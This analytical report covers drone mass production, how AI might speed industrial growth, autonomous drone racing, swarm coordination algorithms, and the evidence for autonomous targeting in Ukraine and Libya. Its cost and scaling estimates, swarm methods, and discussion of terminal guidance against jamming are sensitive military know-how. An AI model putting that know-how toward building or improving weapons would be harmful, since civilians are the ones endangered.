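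China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, and the company ran short of batteries and cameras. Gonzalez and colleagues report that it had to ration batteries to its customers and look for a new supplier in Taiwan. Skydio survived, but it was making only a few thousand drones a month. A country trying to make a million a month would have much more trouble finding substitute suppliers.

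For the next few years, China has something close to a veto over who can make small drones by the million, and it has let both Ukraine and Russia do so. Its control is incomplete because the same motors work in civilian camera drones and in armed ones, and traders can send parts through third countries. That control will also weaken as other countries build plants. The US Army has started making motors, frames and batteries in its own depots, according to the Pentagon's contract-management agency, DCMA.

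### A million and a hundred million

The table below holds today's prices and rates constant. The American price is the average of the two drones in the second phase, including a munition.

| | One million | A hundred million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $500 each | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Cost with a $100 guidance module | $600 million | $60 billion |
| Cost at American prices | $7.25 billion | $725 billion |
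| Time at Ukraine's stated rate | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| Time at Ukraine's and Russia's rates combined | 3 to 4 weeks | 6 to 7 years |
| Time at the American delivery rate | 34 years | 3,400 years |

A hundred million drones would cost less than Britain or Germany spends on defence in a year, but an industry the size of Ukraine's would take about ten years to make them. By then the oldest batteries would be failing, and the radios and software would be long out of date. Ukraine has no such stockpile because its army uses its drones within weeks or months. Anyone who wanted a hundred million at once would need to make them within a year or two, which would require an industry five to ten times the size of Ukraine's.

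Raw materials would not prevent the production of a hundred million drones. If each had a 100 watt-hour battery, they would need 10 gigawatt-hours of cells, about 1% of annual world production. If each had 30 grams of magnets, they would need 3,000 tonnes, or 1–2% of annual output. The world has enough factories to make the parts, but most are in China and have other customers.

### What capable AI would change

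Capable AI would most clearly save design time, but a lack of parts held up the American programme. In the first contest, only 24% of the drones reached 10 km. Six months later, all eleven models that soldiers tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to Harper. The comparison favours the second group, because makers could now enter drones built for distance alone. Still, human engineers improved the designs quickly, even as the firms fell behind on deliveries. AI would help more if it were used to design the parts themselves, for example a motor that needs no Chinese magnets, or to plan the factories that make them.

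A lack of orders or money can also limit production, and engineering talent, whether human or AI, can't make up for missing orders. In RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), an analyst complains that large contracts for Western drone makers "are not coming through". Zelensky says that Ukraine could double its output, and the extra 10 million drones a year would cost about $5 billion at $500 each. Yet Powers reports that 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 is still unused, so money may not be the only thing missing.

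Automating drone assembly would save relatively little labor. If each drone took two hours to assemble, building ten million a year would occupy about 11,000 full-time workers, a small industry even for a country at war. Gonzalez and colleagues quote advice that high volume depends on an "easy-to-assemble product" and that automation should come last. Robots would make more difference in mines, refineries and component plants. They would also help a government that wanted few people to know what it was building.

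In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue that AI could expand industry as a whole in three phases. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. They estimate that such an industry could double about once a year using today's physical technology. In the last phase, manufacturing atom by atom would make it double much faster.

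Growth speeds up in this argument because robots, unlike cars, can work in the factories that make them. Each doubling also gives manufacturers more practice, which lowers costs and shortens the next doubling. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* goes further and discusses a case for doubling every week.

If Ukraine's 10 million drones a year doubled annually, cumulative production would pass a hundred million in three years, instead of ten at a constant rate, and would reach one drone for each person on Earth in just over nine. If output doubled every week, it would pass a hundred million in eight or nine weeks and reach one for each person in about fifteen. However, everything in the supply chain would have to double at the same pace. If assembly plants multiplied and magnet output didn't, many of the plants would sit idle.

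Materials are the first difficulty. A new mine often takes a decade or more to open, with much of that time spent on permits, surveys and construction. AI might speed up the paperwork and planning, but the ore still has to be extracted. Even Rosatom's carbon-fibre plant, which uses known technology and has the backing of a wartime government, is not expected to have its full effect on output until 2029, according to the documents.

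Machine tools also limit how fast a robot industry can grow. A robot factory can copy itself only if it can also make its own equipment and parts, including precision bearings, motor-winding equipment and the tools that make computer chips. Thousands of firms in many countries now share that work. An industry that had to import even 5% of its machinery could grow only as fast as those imports did. Energy is another limit, because world electricity output grows by only a few per cent a year, and an industry that doubled annually would soon need most of the world's electricity. Drones themselves would account for very little of that total.

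*Toward deep automation*, a 2025 essay, accepts that AI will transform manufacturing but rejects the idea of "hordes of robots building more robots". Factories already consist mostly of specialised machines, and people contribute sight, thought and the use of their hands. On this view, AI would spread through existing plants as cameras, software and better machinery. That seems the more likely course for drone parts, which machines already make in large numbers. The resulting large increases in output would come from countries that already have the plants.

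This is why Davidson and Hadshar's first phase may matter most for drones. It requires only workers and factories for AI to direct, not robots, and a tenfold rise from Ukraine's present rate would be a hundred million drones a year. China has the largest industrial base to draw on. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still win the industrial race. For small drones, such a state would start the industrial race ahead.

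## Experiments in autonomous flight and coordination

Mass-produced drones still need pilots unless software can fly them and divide the work among them. Researchers have tested both abilities under controlled conditions. A single autonomous drone can now beat champion human pilots on a known course. Progress with groups has been slower, and the largest swarms shown in public have had a few hundred drones at most.

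### Racing against champions

In drone racing, small quadcopters fly through a series of gates so fast that a slight delay in steering can cause a crash. The first autonomous racers were slow. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the top speed at a 2016 competition as 0.6 metres a second, less than half walking pace. In 2019 a team from Delft University of Technology reached 9.2 metres a second in a contest with a $1 million prize, but human pilots were still faster.

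Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions at racing. In 2022 it won 15 of 25 races against three of them, reaching about 22 metres a second (Kaufmann et al., 2023). Its control software was trained by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in a simulator that scored good flying. To make the simulator match reality, the researchers recorded real flights with motion-capture cameras fixed around the hall, which is hardly possible outside a laboratory.

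The organisers of an April 2025 drone-racing championship in Abu Dhabi banned outside positioning systems and precise measurement of the track. They supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, and each race was two laps.

Delft's entry, MonoRace, won. One neural network picks out the gates in each camera image. The software compares where the gates appear with where they should appear, and combines the result with motion sensor readings and a mathematical model of the drone to estimate the drone's position and speed. A second neural network, with only three layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The system can still fly when half of its images are corrupted.

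The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout, in which their best time was 19.71 seconds. The drone's best time was 16.56 seconds, and its top speed was 100 km/h. The times are better evidence than the victories, because none of the three pilots recorded a finishing time against the drone, and the drone did not record one in the final either.

The fastest software was less reliable. Delft's most reliable version succeeded in 38 of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, slower than the best human time. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of that version's failures to hardware and development work.

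Other teams did less well. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that one team at the same championship reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the time trial and still won podium places. In *On Your Own* (2025), another group's drone beat professional pilots in an arena fitted with measuring equipment but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it.

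The Delft work appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026, according to *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026), but by then there was already a newer result. At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, a human pilot narrowly beat the best autonomous drone. Autonomous software and champion pilots therefore seem to be about evenly matched.

Racing on a known course does not test most of what a military drone has to do. The racing software is given a map of the gates and their exact size and shape, and the team can practise on the track and adjust the software between flights. The hall has no wind, rain or smoke, and nobody jams the drone or hides the gates. The drone never has to search for anything or tell one kind of object from another. Racing shows that a small onboard computer can handle fast flight, which was once seriously doubted, but it is no evidence that the same computer could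 find a particular truck in a town.

Some developers are working on drones that can fly without being given a map in advance. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a Czech team whose software maps the drone's surroundings as it flies. The team finished in the top ten of a contest with thousands of entries. Every team flew the same drone, which had one camera and no GPS.

The 2025 championship also included a race in which four autonomous drones flew at once. Delft's drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest ones but came third because its software had no way to avoid collisions.

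### Flocking, consensus and auctions

Drones in a group have to keep apart, agree on plans and divide up the work. Engineers usually solve these problems with separate methods, all older than modern AI.

Flocking rules keep a group of drones together without collisions. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds would flock if each followed three rules: avoid getting too close to its neighbours, match their direction and speed, and move towards their average position. No bird needs a leader or a view of the whole flock. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. Two drones less than two units apart move away from each other, two drones between two and three units apart move closer together, and drones further apart don't affect each other.

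Consensus lets the group agree on a number, such as a height or a time to turn back, when each drone can communicate only with its neighbours. Suppose three drones fly in a line at different heights, and the outer two are in range of the middle one but not of each other. To reach a common height, in every round each drone moves towards each neighbour's height by a third of the gap between them.

| Round | First drone | Middle drone | Last drone |
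|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 m | 21 m | 57 m |
| 1 | 15 m | 30 m | 45 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |
| 3 | 23.3 m | 30 m | 36.7 m |

The heights approach 30 metres, the average of the three starting heights, even though no drone calculates that average. The method works for any number of drones, as long as a chain of neighbours links each drone to every other.

Drones can divide tasks among themselves by auction. For example, if three survey drones have to photograph a field, a reservoir and a bridge, each one bids the number of minutes it would need to reach each site.

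| | Field | Reservoir | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The simplest auction accepts the lowest bid, removes that drone and site, and repeats. A wins the field with a bid of 2 minutes and C wins the bridge with 5, which leaves B with the reservoir at 7, for a total of 14 minutes of flying. This is wasteful, because A could have gone to the reservoir almost as easily and left the field to B.

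A better auction gives each site a penalty in minutes, starting at zero. Each drone picks the site with the lowest sum of flight time and penalty, then raises that site's penalty until its second choice would be just as good.

1. A picks the field, at 2 minutes. Its second choice is the reservoir, at 3, so it raises the field's price to 1.
2. B also picks the field, which now costs it 3 + 1 = 4. Its second choice is the reservoir, at 7, so it raises the field's price by 3, to 4, and takes the field from A.
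3. The field would now cost A 2 + 4 = 6, so A picks the reservoir, at 3, and raises the reservoir's price to 3.
4. C picks the bridge, at 5. Every drone has a site and the auction ends.

The total is now 11 minutes, the lowest possible. Working versions raise each price by slightly more than this, because a tie can otherwise stall the bidding.

Both auctions assume that every drone receives every bid. If a message is lost, two drones may both assign themselves to the field, leaving none to photograph the reservoir. A common remedy adds a consensus step, in which each drone passes on the best bid it has received for each site until all the drones hold the same list.

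### Why everyone can't talk to everyone

If every drone in a group of n is linked to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 4,950 for 100 drones and about 50 million for 10,000. If each of the 10,000 drones is linked only to its six nearest neighbours, there are 10,000 × 6 / 2 = 30,000 links.

Counting links overstates the amount of transmission, because one radio message can reach every drone in range. But the drones still compete for the same channel. If each sends a 100-byte message ten times a second, 100 drones produce 0.8 megabits a second and 10,000 produce 80. In the larger swarm, each drone would also have to process about 100,000 messages a second. If each drone exchanges messages with only six neighbours, it processes 60 a second regardless of the swarm's size, and drones far enough apart can use the same frequencies.

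Local contact is slower, however. In a square formation of 10,000 drones, with 100 on each side, a single order takes about 100 steps to pass from one edge to the other, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. Averaging by the consensus method would take around 5,000 rounds, or more than eight minutes, to shrink a difference between opposite edges by about two-thirds. That is nearly half the time a small quadcopter can hover. A very large swarm would therefore probably split into smaller groups, each with its own task, and rarely use consensus across the whole swarm.

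### Swarms outside the laboratory

In 2018 Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters as a flock outdoors with no central computer. The drones found their positions by satellite, exchanged them by radio and steered around walls and obstacles that existed only in software. The flocking rules needed careful tuning because messages arrive late and real drones cannot turn instantly. The researchers used a program that imitates evolution to find settings that worked.

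Four years later, Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. Each drone detected the trees with its own camera, planned its own path and broadcast the plan so the others could keep clear. The obstacles were real this time and the drones had no map of them, but the group was a third the size of the earlier one.

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a larger programme, OFFSET, from 2017 to 2021. It aimed for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots that could help soldiers in cities. The contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The operator chose from ready-made tactics, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned vehicles to carry them out.

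Chinese researchers had come close to that number of real vehicles in June 2017, when they flew a record swarm of 117 fixed-wing drones, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre.

### The largest trials of 2025 and 2026

Public demonstrations have grown only modestly since then. In January 2025 Sweden presented a drone swarm meant to accompany ground troops, but the video showed ten quadcopters sending back pictures from above a snowy forest (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*).

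On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television reported the largest recent test, in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones (Asia Society, *PLA Watch 14*, 2026). The National University of Defense Technology ran the test. The drones flew in formation and used algorithms to divide up their tasks (NDTV, *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*).

Two months later, state television showed a system called Atlas, made by the state-owned company CETC. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and that one command vehicle can control up to 96 drones. According to the broadcaster's own record, CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer in the footage says the swarm has identified a target vehicle by itself, and one drone then hits it.

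CETC's engineers also said that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms have made similar claims. That is weak support, since those claims are also unverified. The broadcasts do not report how many attempts were made, how often they failed or whether there was any jamming. A drone that has lost all contact can carry out a stored plan, but it cannot detect that another drone has crashed and left a task undone unless its own sensors pick this up.

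CETC's research institute was more careful in an article in September. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports its warning that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute says that China has mastered formation changes, route planning and task-sharing for large groups of identical fixed-wing drones. It lists several weaknesses:

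- spotting small targets against a cluttered background
- combining different kinds of air, ground and sea vehicles, especially under jamming
- inventing new tactics against an opponent who adapts
- learning during a mission.

A company with swarms to sell has little reason to invent weaknesses, so this list is better evidence than the broadcasts.

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of autonomous vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Competitors must pass increasingly difficult stages, and any that fail one are eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the contest has five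 phases over six months and that the later ones include finding and attacking targets.

The Pentagon has not published any results. On 19 November, ten months after the contest's launch, it said it would publish them when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The public therefore does not know how many vehicles the competing software has controlled or how often it has misinterpreted an order.

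Nobody has publicly flown thousands of drones that adjust to one another, so claims about swarms of that size rest on simulation. Light shows have put more than 10,000 drones in the air, but those were preprogrammed. The gap between 200 and 10,000 probably exists partly because a failed test with thousands of drones would be expensive and dangerous.

### Simulated swarms and break points

Clark and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Santa Barbara, used simulations to study how a swarm's performance changes with its size. They looked for break points, where adding a few more vehicles suddenly makes a large difference or stops making one. In three scenarios, they varied the number of vehicles, their speed and the range of their sensors or weapons, then looked for a formula to put all the results on one curve.

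In the first scenario, 50 to 100 attacking drones flew towards a base and 30 to 400 defenders tried to stop them. The attackers' survival rate fell from nearly one to nearly zero as the number of defenders passed a threshold. Doubling the number of attackers doubled this threshold, while doubling their rate of fire raised it by only about half. Defenders whose weapon range fell below a second threshold needed at least ten times the numbers. This second threshold would be hard to guess, because no rule in the simulation changes abruptly at any particular range.

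The second scenario gives the clearest measure of what communication is worth. Between four and 20 underwater vehicles divide an area into strips and search it while accidents or threats destroy some of them at random. If a lost vehicle has not shared its data, its part of the search is lost too. Clark and colleagues ran the search 9.72 million times and found that coverage depends on the effective size of the group:

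N_eff = (V × R / (λ × A)) × N

Here V is speed, R is sensor range, λ is the rate at which vehicles are lost, A is the area and N is the number of vehicles. With communication, N − 1 replaces N. Vehicles that share data cover nearly the whole area once the effective size reaches one, but without sharing, the effective size has to exceed ten.

Suppose each vehicle travels 10 km on average before it is lost, its sensor reaches 10 metres to each side and the area is one square kilometre. Each vehicle then adds 0.1 to the effective size. A group needs 11 vehicles if they communicate and more than 100 if they don't. The real advantage would be smaller, because the simulation assumes that the whole group learns of a lost vehicle at once, although the vehicles exchange data only with neighbours a few metres away.

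In the third scenario, up to 48 drones chase targets that scatter in different directions. An auction assigns the nearest pursuer to the target that has gone furthest, then moves on to the next target, and repeats this at every moment. The number of targets the group can handle efficiently grows with the number of pursuers raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the pursuers lets them handle about 2.8 times as many targets. The auction requires perfect communication. In one example, a program that planned all the routes together needed only five of the ten available pursuers, but Clark and colleagues warn that it may be too slow to use during a flight.

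The formulas apply only to these models. Clark and colleagues did not check them against real drones, and they left lost messages, delays and limited bandwidth for later work. These problems worsen most in a large swarm, so the curves for a few hundred simulated drones are not a reliable guide to how a hundred thousand real ones would behave.

### Language models as planners

Researchers have mostly used language models to plan for groups of drones, leaving the flying to other software. In *Swarm-GPT* (2023), Jiao and colleagues had a language model write choreography to music for small indoor drones, and a conventional planning program then corrected the paths to prevent collisions. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (2024), Li and colleagues instead had a language model decide each simulated agent's next move. The agents failed to keep their distance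 or hold a formation, though Reynolds's three rules do both with a few lines of arithmetic. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do better, but speed would still be a problem. A large model typically takes a second or more to answer, and a drone at racing speed covers over 20 metres in that time.

The Pentagon's contest divides the work in a similar way. OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). The Decoder reports that several defence officials want all generative AI limited to translation, although SpaceX and xAI are working on the whole project. Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops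 Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Translating orders into numbers that an auction can use is difficult. An order such as "watch the bridge, but stay away from the school" contains a goal, a restriction and several unstated assumptions, including how far away is far enough. If the software makes a mistake in translation, the mistake goes to every drone at once, whereas a pilot who misunderstands an order misdirects only one.

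Coordination methods such as flocking, consensus and auctions need little computing and already work for dozens or hundreds of drones, including small groups at the front in Ukraine. Scaling to tens of thousands requires radios that cope with crowding and jamming, dependable hardware and many expensive test flights, not general AI. Smarter AI on the ground cannot get a message through a jammed channel, though better planning could reduce the number of messages the drones need to send.

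Capable AI would help more with the weaknesses that CETC lists. It could write the software that connects different kinds of vehicles, devise tactics, and test them in millions of simulated battles. But simulations can miss causes of failure. Delft's simulator predicted real lap times closely but was a poor guide to how often the drone would crash, because it left out the drone's mistakes in reading its camera images. A swarm designed mostly in simulation could also have flaws that its developers might not discover until they flew it.

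## Autonomy in drones used in war

Most armed drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, but software now does part of the flying. By December 2026 both armies had drones that navigate without satellite signals and drones that steer themselves into a target a person has chosen. A much smaller number reportedly choose the target as well. The evidence for those comes mostly from companies that sell drones and officials of countries at war, and outsiders have examined wreckage in only a few cases.

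### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen. Software then looks for the marked patch in each new camera image and keeps the drone heading towards it. The simplest versions follow a pattern of light and dark without recognising it as a truck, and may lose it if the truck drives behind trees. This is far easier than searching for a target, because a person has already found it and the software steers for only a short time. An FPV drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 300 metres in 15 seconds.

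Jamming made the final seconds the weakest part of a piloted attack. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise, and soldiers usually place jammers close to whatever they want to protect. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger for the same transmitter power. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons, notes that terminal guidance reduces both problems. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes another response to jamming, controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

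Terminal guidance spread quickly. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By August 2026, both sides were using machine vision at scale, but only for terminal guidance, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Many drones probably still lack terminal guidance. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) describes one of the larger known orders for drones with targeting software, which amounts to less than 1% of Ukraine's annual FPV drone production.

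### Hit rates with and without it

No army seems to have published a controlled comparison of drones with and without terminal guidance. The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These appear to be estimates from Ukrainian soldiers and developers. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module, has claimed that the module makes missions two to four times as successful.

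Both claims depend on how often ordinary drones hit, and estimates vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, who interview Ukrainian units at the front, reported in 2025 that 60–80% of FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in an FPV unit, put his team's success rate at 43%. He counted a mission as a success only if the drone reached the right target and its charge went off. When he included missions the team had to turn down, for example because of bad weather, the rate fell to 20–30%.

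The value of guidance depends heavily on the hit rate without it. At $500 a drone and a 15% hit rate, each hit costs about $3,300. A $100 guidance module that raised the rate to 75% would cut this to $800. If the rate were already Jajcay's 43%, the same module would cut the cost per hit only from about $1,160 to $800, and even perfect guidance would multiply the number of hits by only about 2.3.

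The hit rate also depends on which drones a unit counts. Suppose it launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 45 hit. The hit rate is 45% of launches or 75% of lock-ons. A manufacturer can reasonably prefer the second figure, since its software can't help a drone that crashed on the way, but an army has to pay for all 100.

The Washington Times reported that AI-assisted Ukrainian teams recorded 18,000 verified Russian casualties in September 2025, twice as many as a year earlier. The increase is weak evidence of better accuracy, because Ukraine was also flying far more drones. Some Ukrainians were disappointed with the early software. The AI entrepreneur Vitaliy Goncharuk told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting "often failed to handle edge cases" and that fibre-optic control had worked much better.

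### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The evidence that drones had chosen their own targets in war long rested on a few sentences about Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo there described attacks in 2020 on retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Among the weapons used, it listed "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It said these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newspapers around the world took this to mean that a robot had hunted down a person for the first time.

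The panel's phrase "programmed to attack" describes what the drone could do, but the panel did not state which mode its operators had used. It published photographs of a Kargu-2 recovered in Libya, but the wreckage proves only that the drone was there. The panel also did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2.

The manufacturer, STM, was not a reliable source. Its advertising had described the drone as capable of autonomous operation, which helped to sell it. After the panel's findings became news, its chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, which protected the company from a scandal. Without flight records, whether a Kargu-2 chose a target in Libya will probably remain unknown.

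### The V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukraine has recovered examples. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described it as a small propeller aircraft with a camera and an Nvidia computer, and said its main feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself. The hardware makes this plausible, but it does not show how often Russian crews let the drone choose its own targets. Some examples reportedly carried a modem for mobile networks, which might have let a person watch or step in.

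A strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-examined case so far. A Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists studied its wreckage and that of other Molniyas used against the city, and then spoke to the New York Times. According to Meduza, they had several reasons to think that the drones were autonomous:

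- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- An Nvidia computer inside held unencrypted pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.
- The code showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

The specialists believe that an operator chose the gas station and that the drone then searched for a target there. It had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached one because it failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

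The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone that only followed stored pictures to a fixed point would not need an antenna either. The code is therefore the most important finding, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it had made them, but this does not show what the software did. The New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

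The Insider reports that Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. A person chose the gas station, but the software would have chosen which tank to hit, so whether the drone chose its own target depends on which of these counts as the target. The specialists' account suggests that the drone had more independence than terminal guidance allows, because no person marked anything on a screen, but far less than a drone that searches a city for something to attack.

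Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

### The strike on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones, and reports soon followed that the drones had "autonomous guidance". This may just mean that they navigated without satellites, whereas drones that chose their own targets would be a large change.

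American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by camera in the 1980s, comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does the same with a unit that weighs about 20 kg and uses a processor of 1980s design, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute. A newer Russian module called Susanin uses a computer the size of a credit card, and Russia fits it to its Molniya drones and its jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported in October that Russia was expected to start using Susanin widely at night, which might force Ukraine to darken its roads again. Susanin guides a drone to a place but does not by itself select a target there.

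The claim about the 2 December strike became stronger as publications repeated it. In her issue of 5 December, Kryzhanivska wrote that Russia had struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. To support the claim about the strike, she linked to a 3 December news story on AIN, a Ukrainian technology site. That story drew on the investigation by Molfar, to which AIN had contributed. But the investigation was already online on 30 November, two days before the strike, so it cannot be evidence of which drones Russia used that day.

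Molfar Intelligence Institute was also more careful than Kryzhanivska in describing target selection. It stated as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep going after they lose contact with the operator. But it attributed to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some can search for and choose targets by themselves. Kryzhanivska's summary left out that attribution, which made an official claim look like a finding.

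Other evidence about the attacks on Kyiv is more direct, though it also comes mainly from officials. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Скуратов, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Zelensky, told the newspaper that when such a drone is jammed, it may keep searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, or it may strike wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports the second behaviour. A drone can strike at random without recognising anything, so a hit on an arbitrary building is poor evidence that the drone selected it.

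The number of drones does not show how autonomous they were either. Ukraine's air force counted 77 on the night of 2 December, 52 of them jet-powered (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*). This count excludes the daytime attack, and the type of engine does not show what guided the drones. Some Geran drones carry radio links that let a person steer them to a target (TWZ, *Russia's New Geran-5 Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched*).

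The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia flew the drones by day to test and adjust their camera guidance. Daylight would give the cameras clearer pictures, but Russia may also have wanted to frighten people on their way to work. Some of the drones over Kyiv probably used cameras to navigate or to home in on targets. Nobody has yet published an examination of wreckage showing that a drone chose its own target there on 2 December.

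### Several drones for each operator

Ukraine has made more visible progress in letting one person handle several drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 6 November 2026) describes a system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

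If a delivery flight takes 20 minutes, a pilot who flies each drone all the way can deliver at most three loads an hour. If the drones fly themselves until the last three minutes and the pilot staggers the launches, the limit rises to 20 an hour, although loading, batteries and losses would keep the real number well below that.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry did not give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also received more drones. It wants to expand the programme, so it had a reason to choose a successful example. The claim that the drones are "invulnerable" to electronic warfare is overstated. By the ministry's account they rely on secure communications, and the operator still needs a working link at the end.

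The ministry did not describe the drones adjusting to one another in flight, so the system is closer to a well-planned salvo than to a swarm. There are reports of real swarm attacks, but they involve small groups of drones.

| Drones | Reported size | Where the figure comes from | Reported coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with software from the firm Swarmer, 2025 | Usually 3, at most 8 | Soldiers and the company, in the Wall Street Journal | People choose the area, and software settles the timing and order of attack |
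| Russian V2U, 2025 | About 7 | Beskrestnov | The drones seem to keep formation by camera |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 | Ukrainian investigators, in Meduza | They flew together without radio signals |

The Swarmer case is the strongest example of a swarm. The newspaper reported more than a hundred such attacks. The Molniyas could not exchange radio messages, so they were probably flying the same stored route. All of these groups are smaller than the flock of 30 that researchers flew outdoors in 2018. Likely reasons for the small groups are the cost of drones, crowded radio channels and jamming. Units may also have little use for larger groups, since three drones are enough for most trenches and vehicles.

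### Why people still choose most targets

Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). That could mean drones that pick targets or, closer to what Ukraine already does, software at headquarters that plans attacks for people to carry out. The Ukrainian AI official Danylo Tsvok described a more modest aim, telling AP that the goal was to be efficient, not to reach "100% autonomy". A Ukrainian National Guard drone developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that both sides could already build fully autonomous weapons but did not use them widely.

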